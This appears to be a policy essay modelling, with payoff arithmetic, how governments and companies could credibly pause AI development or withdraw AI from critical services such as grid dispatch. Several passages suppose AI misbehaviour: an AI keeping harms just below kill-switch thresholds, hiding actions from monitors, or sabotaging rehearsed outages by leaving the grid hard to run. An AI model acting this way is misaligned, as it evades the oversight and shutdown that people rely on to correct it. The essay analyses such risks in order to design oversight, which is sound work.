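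Let *q* be the chance of discovering a secret advance within the window. Cheating then has an expected payoff of

*q* · 1.0 + (1 − *q*) · 3.2,

which is less than 2.5 when *q* is above 32 per cent. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month and the window lasts *w* months, then *q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months long, which it is until month 18.9.

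| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the limit falls to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the pause is worth more to them and the limit rises to month 25.5.

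Agreement is harder between closer rivals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, that is more than either country would pay for.

Gan also uses the scenario's own risks, which are an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent in a three-year pause. The danger of a race justifies the pause, but it also means that at first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race if the follower broke the agreement, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

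The dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence on how much governments value survival or control, and chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The standard of deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of detection would have to spend about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

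Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far beyond month 18.9. But Gan assumes a secret programme's computing power keeps growing at the usual rate. Plan A would put new chips under joint control, so a cheater would have to rely mostly on chips it had already hidden. If those controls worked, the window would shrink more slowly.

### Checking on AI already in use

Running AI is easier to hide than training it. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while one copy of the finished model needs only a tiny fraction of them. The 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss would be plenty to run dispatch on a national grid. Plan A also allows data centres that serve customers to stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but inspectors would need access to them under a withdrawal agreement.

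People can often see whether a public service is running without AI. Inspectors can watch human dispatchers at work. A neighbour on the same power grid can check its own measurements for adjustments too fast for people to make. Customers notice when a bank takes days to process wages.

A utility could still have its dispatchers read out instructions from a hidden AI. But it would have to slow the AI down to human speed and give up some of the savings, so it would gain less by cheating. Work that the public never sees, such as intelligence analysis or military planning, is harder to inspect. Defence is also where a country has the most to lose by withdrawing alone.

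The stability of a withdrawal agreement may also change over time, though not necessarily in the same direction. Hidden AI gets easier to run as models become more efficient, but staff also relearn their jobs, which reduces the loss from withdrawal. In the two-country prisoner's dilemma, a country no longer gains by cheating once that loss falls from 10 units to below 8. If people relearn faster than AI becomes easier to hide, the agreement becomes more stable.

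### Trade penalties for outsiders

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club that penalizes countries for staying outside it. Members would commit to a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, agreements without penalties cut emissions only minimally, but a small tariff could sustain a large club with deep cuts. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs.

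A club for withdrawing AI could work similarly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 2 units by staying out. If it exports 100 units of goods to members and its exporters bear the whole tariff, a 3 per cent rate would make joining the better choice. The tariff would apply to everything the country sells to members, so customs officers wouldn't have to work out which goods AI helped to make.

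But the threat of a tariff also has to be credible, and imposing one would raise prices for the members' own voters and might lead the outsider to retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would be difficult to negotiate. A club of small countries could hardly punish the United States or China, especially if its members bought their chips from one of them. And no plausible tariff would persuade a government to give up AI that it believed would decide a war.

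### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage as a deterrent, ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading powers. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

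The threat of sabotage could discourage a country from staying outside an agreement, since it would gain little from AI that a rival would soon destroy. But an attack on a data centre could start a war, and the attacker might be wrong about what the data centre was being used for. Sabotage may also only delay a country's AI development. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed the country's nuclear programme without ending it.

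Sabotage is even less suited to AI that is already in use. Spoiling a training run costs a company money, but disabling the AI that runs a power grid is an attack on the grid. If the two countries share that grid, the attacker may also cause a blackout at home. Copies of a finished model can also run in many places, so destroying one data centre might not remove it.

Plan A proposes ways for countries to retaliate against each other without killing anyone. Each country would let the other hold switches that disable its newest computers, or would build those computers in third countries, where the other could destroy them. A government might accept this for research computers, but accepting it for a system that dispatches electricity would be reckless, because the rival could then cut off the power whenever it liked.

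### What the 2026 initiatives bind anyone to do

The agreements and proposals of 2026 asked for much less than any of this.

| Initiative | Who took part | What it asks of them | Penalty for not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Leading AI companies | Nothing beyond acknowledging the problem | None |
| Amodei's proposal, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the first step only | Admit outside evaluators | Loss of reputation |
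| White House accord, September | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |
| US-China dialogue, September to November | The two governments | Hold talks, warn of incidents and keep people involved in military decisions | None announced |

The July letter's signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The letter could describe either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

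Amodei went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, then coordinate their pace of development, and finally seek global cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. But ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the evaluators. Evaluators could help in an assurance game by showing each company what the others are doing, but they don't stop any company from going faster.

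Amodei also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily objected that the group had drafted its rules before inviting others to join. Gan's model suggests why a wider lead is hard to combine with an agreement to pause. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but a follower that expects to do badly in a race gains less from a pause. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control at stake instead of half, the agreement holds only until month 10.8.

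Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September with President Trump. The accord covers how each company supervises itself. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It doesn't make one company's restraint depend on another's, so it isn't a conditional commitment.

The governments have moved more slowly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September without reaching a formal AI agreement. The two countries did agree to start a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the subject, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence" and China calls AI in the statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation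 On AI* (2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

On 19 November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety guardrails, without giving details. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that neither country would launch a major military operation without a person being involved.

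That promise comes closest to joint withdrawal, because it keeps AI out of a particular job in both countries. But neither country is known to have given AI that job, so neither had to remove anything. Bessent described no inspections, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved one made by AI.

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

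### When companies agree to stop

Companies that agree to hold back together may violate the US Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies that make these chatbots. They claim that the companies' agreement to slow AI makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to the companies deciding this privately among themselves. The suit might fail, since it isn't clear that the companies agreed on anything beyond evaluators. Even so, it gives other companies a reason to avoid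 talks about such agreements.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption.

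It is less clear whether the law already allows a joint slowdown. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, but that guidance doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how antitrust law would treat a slowdown. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. His argument is stronger when companies can point to a specific danger than when they just agree to go slower.

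Agreeing to withdraw AI together may also create antitrust risk when the companies involved buy the AI from suppliers. If ten banks agree to stop using AI in their payment systems, they are jointly refusing to buy from its suppliers. Madhavi Singh, writing about an earlier AI consortium, lists group boycotts among the practices that the Sherman Act prohibits. A supplier that lost all ten contracts would have a strong motive to sue. Each bank could lawfully decide on its own to withdraw, but a bank that avoids withdrawing alone by making its decision depend on the other nine is much closer to an unlawful agreement.

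The banks could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a plan. Singh notes that the department issued such letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. A letter doesn't rule out a later case, but makes one much less likely. An order from the banking regulator for all ten to withdraw would be safer still, because the banks would then be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. But Ferguson's worry about competition would remain if the largest banks helped write that rule and smaller ones couldn't afford the extra staff.

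## Lowering the cost of withdrawal and binding decision-makers in advance

Joint withdrawal needs partners, who can refuse, stall or cheat. But a government or company acting alone can make its threat to withdraw AI labor more believable. It can reduce what it would lose by carrying out the threat and make it harder for itself to back down.

### How much work the fallback has to replace

On the grid, fallback capacity could consist of a crew of dispatchers who still practise, written procedures for balancing supply and demand by hand, and conventional software. The crew would also need records that the AI can't alter. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law lets people halt machines, recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them.

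A single decision-maker would lose 40 units of output by withdrawing the dispatch AI and would remove a danger of only 28 units. It therefore does better to leave the AI in place. If human dispatchers can replace a share *f* of the lost output, the loss falls to 40(1 − *f*), which is less than 28 once *f* is above 30 per cent. The dispatchers can therefore be much worse at the job than the AI and still make the threat to withdraw it credible.

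A smaller fallback also helps, because a lower penalty for backing down is then enough to make the threat credible. The penalty has to exceed 12 with no fallback, but only 4 if the fallback replaces 20 per cent of the lost output.

Most of a fallback's value may come from deterring the AI from misbehaving. Suppose the AI has a 20 per cent chance of misbehaving in any year if the threat of withdrawal is empty, and a 2 per cent chance if it is credible. With an empty threat, the decision-maker loses an average of 5.6 units a year. A fallback that replaces half the lost output cuts the loss from withdrawal to 20 units, which makes the threat credible and reduces the average yearly loss to 0.4. If the AI went on misbehaving as often as before, the fallback would save only 1.6 units a year instead of 5.2. An auditor who judges the dispatchers by how often they have taken over will therefore undervalue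 them.

### When a rival keeps its AI

Fallback helps a government less when it has a rival. In the assurance game, a country that withdraws alone removes only 5 units of expected harm from blackouts but suffers a competitive loss of 8. Even if its dispatchers replaced everything the AI did, the country would be 3 units worse off than if it had kept the AI.

Fallback does make joint withdrawal easier to reach. If withdrawal causes a loss of *K*, each government will withdraw only if it thinks the probability that the other will withdraw is above (3 + *K*)/21. This threshold is 62 per cent at the original loss of 10, and 14 per cent when complete fallback reduces the loss to zero. If dependence has already pushed the loss to 40, fallback has to replace more than 55 per cent of the output before either government would withdraw, even if it were certain that the other would.

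In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that withdraws alone removes more of the danger, so a fallback can end the dilemma. If the fallback replaces more than 30 per cent of the 10 units lost, the country does better to withdraw whatever its neighbour does.

These results assume that the competitive loss stays at 8 however good the fallback is. That would be right if factories left because they distrusted any grid without AI. But if they left because power had become expensive and unreliable, a good fallback would keep some of them. If the competitive loss shrinks in proportion to the lost output, withdrawing alone in the assurance game causes a loss of 18(1 − *f*), and is worthwhile when fallback replaces more than 72 per cent of the AI's output.

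Jackson goes further and argues that resilience can itself be a competitive advantage. Long-run advantage depends on how much benefit a country keeps after paying for AI accidents, so a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake one that started first. This is plausible if accidents are frequent and expensive, but Jackson assumes that they are, using hypothetical scenarios. If accidents are rare, keeping dispatchers on standby just makes electricity more expensive every year, and the country loses some business before it has withdrawn any AI labor.

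### Falling back to a weaker AI

Besides having people take over, a company that has to shut down a dangerous AI can temporarily move its work to a weaker model that the company trusts more, or to software without AI. This approach is called safe fallback. Suppose the developer of the dispatch AI learns that copies of its newest model are helping someone attack the grid. The developer warns its customers and sends their requests to last year's model, which it has already adapted and tested for dispatch. Extra engineers watch the grid until the developer has found and repaired the fault.

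The older model might replace 80 per cent of the lost output, which would cut the loss from 40 to 8 and make the threat to remove the newest model very credible. But this is supplier substitution, and the grid still depends on AI labor. If one company trained both models similarly, both may have the fault. Safe fallback therefore works best for new faults that engineers can trace to one version. It does not make a threat to stop using AI altogether more credible, and it may weaken that threat if utilities dismiss their dispatchers because they have a spare model.

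### What existing rules demand

Finance has the most developed rules. British regulators require firms to set a limit on disruption to each important service and to show that they could stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required similar testing since January 2025. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that both sets of rules already cover AI, because they apply to whatever technology a service depends on. A bank could presumably comply by keeping a second AI supplier, so the rules don't guarantee that people could run its payments without AI.

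Limits on downtime are also better at catching outages than errors. A credit-scoring model may stay within such a limit, answering every application on time, while its decisions get steadily worse. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a model may become before the firm treats the service as having failed.

Hospitals in the United States test their emergency generators every month. North American grid operators must be able to move to a backup control room within two hours of losing the main one, and must test this every year by running the backup for at least two hours. But the backup control room could run the same AI as the main one. Perez examined the main US continuity rules for hospitals and banks, along with the grid's rules on recovering from cyberattacks, and found no requirement to deliver services without AI.

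Aviation offers a closer precedent, since US rules adopted in 2013 require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator, including with unreliable airspeed readings. Regulators wrote these rules with autopilots in mind, but they could ask grid dispatchers for the same kind of proof. A utility would have to show that named people had run the grid without AI within the past year, and for how long.

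Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a general duty to maintain a minimum service while AI is interrupted, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Each industry would set its own minimum. The supervising authority would also need to be able to work without the AI it might order stopped.

### Who pays for idle dispatchers

Without such a duty, firms will tend to leave the expense to each other. Suppose ten utilities share a grid, and a reserve crew costs each of them 3 units a year. Each crew is worth half a unit to every utility, because utilities can lend each other crews in an emergency, and because a regulator's threat to withdraw AI labor is more believable when more of the grid can run without it. If all ten keep a crew, each gains 5 and pays 3. But a utility that dismisses its crew saves 3 and loses only half a unit, so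 each has a reason to rely on the other nine, and the grid ends up with no crews.

Competition makes this worse because a utility that pays for a crew has to charge more, and rivals can hire away the dispatchers it trains.

A firm may even gain from being visibly unprepared for a withdrawal. If regulators know that a bank would collapse without its AI, they will hesitate to order a withdrawal, and the bank keeps a profitable system. When every bank reasons this way, the regulators' threat is not credible, just as a government's threat not to build levees is not credible when homeowners on a flood plain count on it to build them.

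A regulator can require every utility to keep a crew, or charge all ten a levy and run a shared reserve. Many electricity markets already pay power stations to be available even when nobody needs them. Inspectors would have to watch the crews at work, because a firm under pressure to save money can keep a fallback plan on file after its last dispatcher has left. The expense would fall on all domestic rivals but not on foreign ones.

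### Why people don't press the button

Even a government that could cope without AI might not act. In the essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman describes how people put off drastic decisions. In 2005 the mayor of New Orleans resisted ordering an evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, too late for more than 70,000 people to leave. In 2022 NASA kept a rocket worth billions of dollars on its launch pad while managers hoped a storm forecast would improve. By the time a hurricane was clearly coming, they could no longer move the rocket indoors.

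Waiting a little longer seems reasonable each time, because the harm from acting is certain and the evidence may soon improve. Newman adds that the person with authority over an AI usually works among people who want it to stay on, and knows all the reasons for leaving it alone. The reason for shutting it down will be new and easy to doubt.

Newman's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within a week. The board had the legal power to remove him, but employees were about to sell shares at a price that reportedly depended on his staying. One reader of the essay replied that the board failed because it never gave a good reason, and that people would accept switching off an AI if they were given a good reason. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it means someone would have to explain the AI's misbehaviour, which may be hard to describe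 and harder to prove.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents of AI-caused harm that Perez studied, nobody stopped the system. In about a third of these (340), somebody could have stopped it and didn't. In another 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. The database mostly records harms such as deepfakes, and it probably misses cases where someone quietly stopped a system in time. The figures are therefore poor evidence about power grids, but they suggest that people often don't stop a system even when they have an off switch and the authority to use it.

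### Triggers, independent officials and legal powers

A government that expects to hesitate can try to give up its power to decide later. Kydland and Prescott's theory implies that it should do so while it still wants the threat carried out. Each method below requires someone to recognise the trigger and leaves someone able to undo the commitment.

| Arrangement | Who recognises the trigger | Who can undo it | What a false alarm does |
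|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | A panel or measurement applying a fixed test | Whoever wrote the rule | Removes a safe AI, with nobody free to make an exception |
| Permission that lapses unless renewed | The body that renews it | The same body, by renewing without a proper check | Removes a safe AI until the body renews the permission |
| Independent official | The official, relying largely on the developer's evidence | Legislators, or whoever appoints a more lenient successor | Removes a safe AI until the official admits the mistake |
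| Legal power to remove a model | The authority that holds the power | The same authority, by not using it | Cuts off every customer, including those without fallback |

An automatic trigger might require the government to withdraw the AI after any blackout that independent engineers blame on it. The government would then lose 40 units to remove a danger of 28, so the trigger is worthwhile only if it deters enough misbehaviour. Suppose it cuts the chance of misbehaviour from 20 to 2 per cent a year. The average yearly loss from misbehaviour then falls by 4.8 units, from 5.6 (20 per cent of 28) to 0.8 (2 per cent of 40). Each false alarm loses 40 units, so one about every eight years would cancel that benefit. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an AI or developer that expects removal anyway gains less by behaving well.

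The greater weakness of binding rules is that they can be repealed. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that were meant to be unpleasant enough to force a budget deal. No deal came, and the cuts began in March 2013. In April they forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid days off, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week Congress let the aviation agency move money to bring the controllers back, while most of the other cuts continued. Congress therefore kept the automatic rule where few voters noticed its effects but relaxed it for a critical function. Companies can drop their own rules even more easily, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

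Another option is to make removal the default. Permission to run AI dispatch could expire every six months unless a regulator renewed it, so that officials who wanted to avoid a decision would end up withdrawing the AI. Some researchers want to build this into AI chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator renewed their authorisation. Perez notes that the outcome then depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. Renewal can also become a habit, as when Trump kept extending TikTok's deadline for a year.

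Delegation gives the decision to someone with different priorities. The economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People then expect low inflation and agree to lower wage rises, which helps keep inflation down. But such a banker does less to protect jobs when the economy suffers an unexpected shock. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation more weight than society does, but not unlimited weight.

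A safety official who weights danger one and a half times as heavily as the public does would value the danger of 28 at 42, and would withdraw the AI despite the loss of 40. The same official would also withdraw it for a danger of 27, leaving the public 13 units worse off. An official who weights danger twice as heavily would withdraw the AI for any danger above 20, leaving the public up to 20 units worse off. The best choice is therefore someone only slightly more cautious than the public. If a fallback cut the loss to 30, an official who weighted danger just 8 per cent more than the public would be cautious enough.

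Newman also wants an independent body to decide, and compares it to the range safety officer who can destroy an off-course rocket. That officer can see where the rocket is going, and a central banker can read inflation figures that anybody can check. But an AI regulator has to rely largely on the developer, which knows most about the system and has the most to lose if the system stops. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models, and wants utilities and hospitals to report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

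How long the official stays independent depends on how hard it is to change the law that establishes the post. Congress could change the Federal Reserve's powers with an ordinary statute, but changing the European Central Bank's powers requires every EU country to agree to amend a treaty. A body that could switch off payment systems would come under pressure much faster than a central bank, whose decisions take months to affect most households.

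### Powers that nobody has to use

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding provisions for stopping AI, and only three of those apply to a system that is already running. In the European Union, the Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vietnam's authorities can suspend a system after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but no agency is in charge of making the shutdown procedure work.

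The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary act after an AI had unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An AI could try to stay just below those thresholds, but the secretary could also act if it interfered with a shutdown order or hid its actions from monitors, even if nobody was hurt. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. If withdrawal would cost a company $600 million, the fines could reach that amount in 30 days.

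These penalties would encourage companies to obey an order without giving the government a reason to issue one. The secretary "may" issue an order but would face no penalty for failing to, and the European Commission has the same freedom. Such powers make withdrawal possible without committing anyone to it, so an AI or developer still has to ask whether the official would want to use them. A law could require the official to order withdrawal when the test is met or, within a few days, publish reasons for not doing so. Publishing reasons would raise the audience cost of backing down while still allowing for mistakes.

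Perez proposes that each emergency order state when the AI may return and expire after a short period unless officials justify it again. This limits the harm from a false alarm, so short orders are safer when mistakes are likely. But they also let a hesitant government end a withdrawal by doing nothing. When officials are likely to back down, it is safer to have the AI's permission to work expire instead, because then doing nothing keeps the AI out.

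Some shutdown powers are so broad that a threat to use them isn't credible. An amendment proposed in the British Parliament would let the government shut down whole data centres in an AI emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A data centre that hosts a dangerous AI may also host hospital records and payroll software, so a minister would hesitate to close it unless the danger was extreme.

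### Threatening to withdraw only some of the AI

A smaller threat is easier to believe. Suppose the government can return the grid to human dispatch a quarter at a time, starting with the regions where dispatchers are best prepared, so that each quarter is harder to run without the AI than the one before. Removing the AI from the whole grid would still cause a loss of 40 and eliminate a danger of 28. The party under threat gains 40 by misbehaving and loses 100 if the AI is removed everywhere.

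| Share of the grid withdrawn | Loss from withdrawal | Danger removed | Net gain to the government | Loss to the party under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Half | 10 | 14 | 4 | 50 |
| Three quarters | 22.5 | 21 | −1.5 | 75 |
| All | 40 | 28 | −12 | 100 |

The government would carry out a threat to withdraw a quarter of the AI labor, but the party under threat would lose only 25 and so would misbehave anyway. A threat to withdraw everything would deter that party if the party believed it. A threat to withdraw half is credible and severe enough, except that after the misbehaviour the government would rather stop at a quarter, because it gains 4.5 that way instead of 4. A penalty of just over half a unit for stopping early would solve this. A threat to withdraw everything would need a penalty of more than 16.5, because the government gains 4.5 by stopping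 at a quarter and loses 12 by withdrawing everything.

The example assumes that each quarter of the grid carries a quarter of the danger. If the AI could black out the whole grid from any one region, a partial withdrawal would cost the developer revenue without reducing the danger. Partial threats are therefore better suited to careless companies than to an AI that could cause all of its damage from one place.

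The *AI Kill Switch Act* takes a graduated approach. The secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to slow an AI down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the work to a backup or an earlier version. Congressman Lieu's office says the aim is to match the response to the incident's severity. Small steps should also reduce the hesitation Newman describes, since an official who slows the AI down on weak evidence can easily reverse the decision. But an official who always has a milder step available may never take a serious one, and each step gives the AI's beneficiaries time to organise.

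Withdrawn AI labor can also be restored in stages, which shows the developer that fixing problems will be rewarded. In June 2026 Anthropic regained permission in stages to supply Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after it had trained a filter to block the method shown to bypass Fable's safeguards.

### Rehearsed outages

A government can also practise withdrawal, for example by having human dispatchers run one region with the AI disconnected for a day every three months. The dispatchers would keep their skills, and the government would learn, without having to ask the AI, how damaging a withdrawal would be.

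Rehearsals can also show that a government is prepared, because an unprepared one would lose too much by holding them. Suppose a prepared government loses half a unit from a day without AI, an unprepared one loses 3 units, and being believed to be prepared is worth 2. Only the prepared government gains by holding the rehearsal, so anyone who sees one can infer that the fallback works. A written plan doesn't show this, because any government can write one.

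Netflix has used a similar method for years. Its Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, which pushes engineers to build services that keep running when a server fails. Netflix can take this risk because the worst outcome is an interrupted film. A grid operator would have to start with a small region in mild weather, and success there would be weak evidence of how the grid would perform in a cold week in January.

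Practice also exposes mistakes in the shutdown. In 2016 Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay after users taught it to write offensive messages, then accidentally turned it back on about a week later. Newman points out that Microsoft ran its own copies of GPT-4, so OpenAI couldn't have shut down every copy by itself. A useful rehearsal would therefore include every company that runs the AI, and someone would check afterwards that the AI had stayed off.

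A strategically capable AI might try to make rehearsals fail, for instance by handing over the grid in a state that is hard for people to manage. Surprise rehearsals would make this harder. A successful rehearsal is good evidence that a government could withdraw the AI, but weaker evidence that it would, because everyone involved knows the AI will be back the next day.

### Paying those who lose

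Compensation can reduce resistance to withdrawal. In the earlier lobbying example, withdrawal would make ten million households better off by $160 each and cost three AI companies $600 million. If each household paid $60 to compensate the companies, it would still be $100 better off, and the companies would have no reason to lobby against the withdrawal.

If a developer were compensated for everything it lost in a withdrawal, the threat would give it no financial reason to prevent misbehaviour. Compensation should therefore go to the developer's customers and their workers, or to other developers whose safe systems a general withdrawal also removes, and not to the company at fault.

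Compensating customers creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a utility faces a 20 per cent chance of a withdrawal each year, which would cost it 20 units without a reserve crew and 5 with one. The crew saves it an average of 3 units a year, so a crew that costs 2 a year is worth keeping. If the government promises to cover half of any loss, the crew saves the utility only 1.5, and the utility dismisses it. A fixed payment of 5 to every utility after a withdrawal avoids this, because a utility receives the same amount with or without a crew. Utilities with a crew would be fully compensated, and those without one would still lose 15.

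The promise to pay has to be credible too. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany ordered its nuclear power stations to close early. The owners sued, and the government settled with four of them in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. AI users who expected ten years in court would lobby against a withdrawal as hard as if they had been offered nothing. A government could reassure them by collecting a small levy on AI use in critical functions and putting it in a fund that pays out automatically when a withdrawal begins. The levy would also make AI labor slightly more expensive and so give utilities another reason to keep some of their dispatchers.
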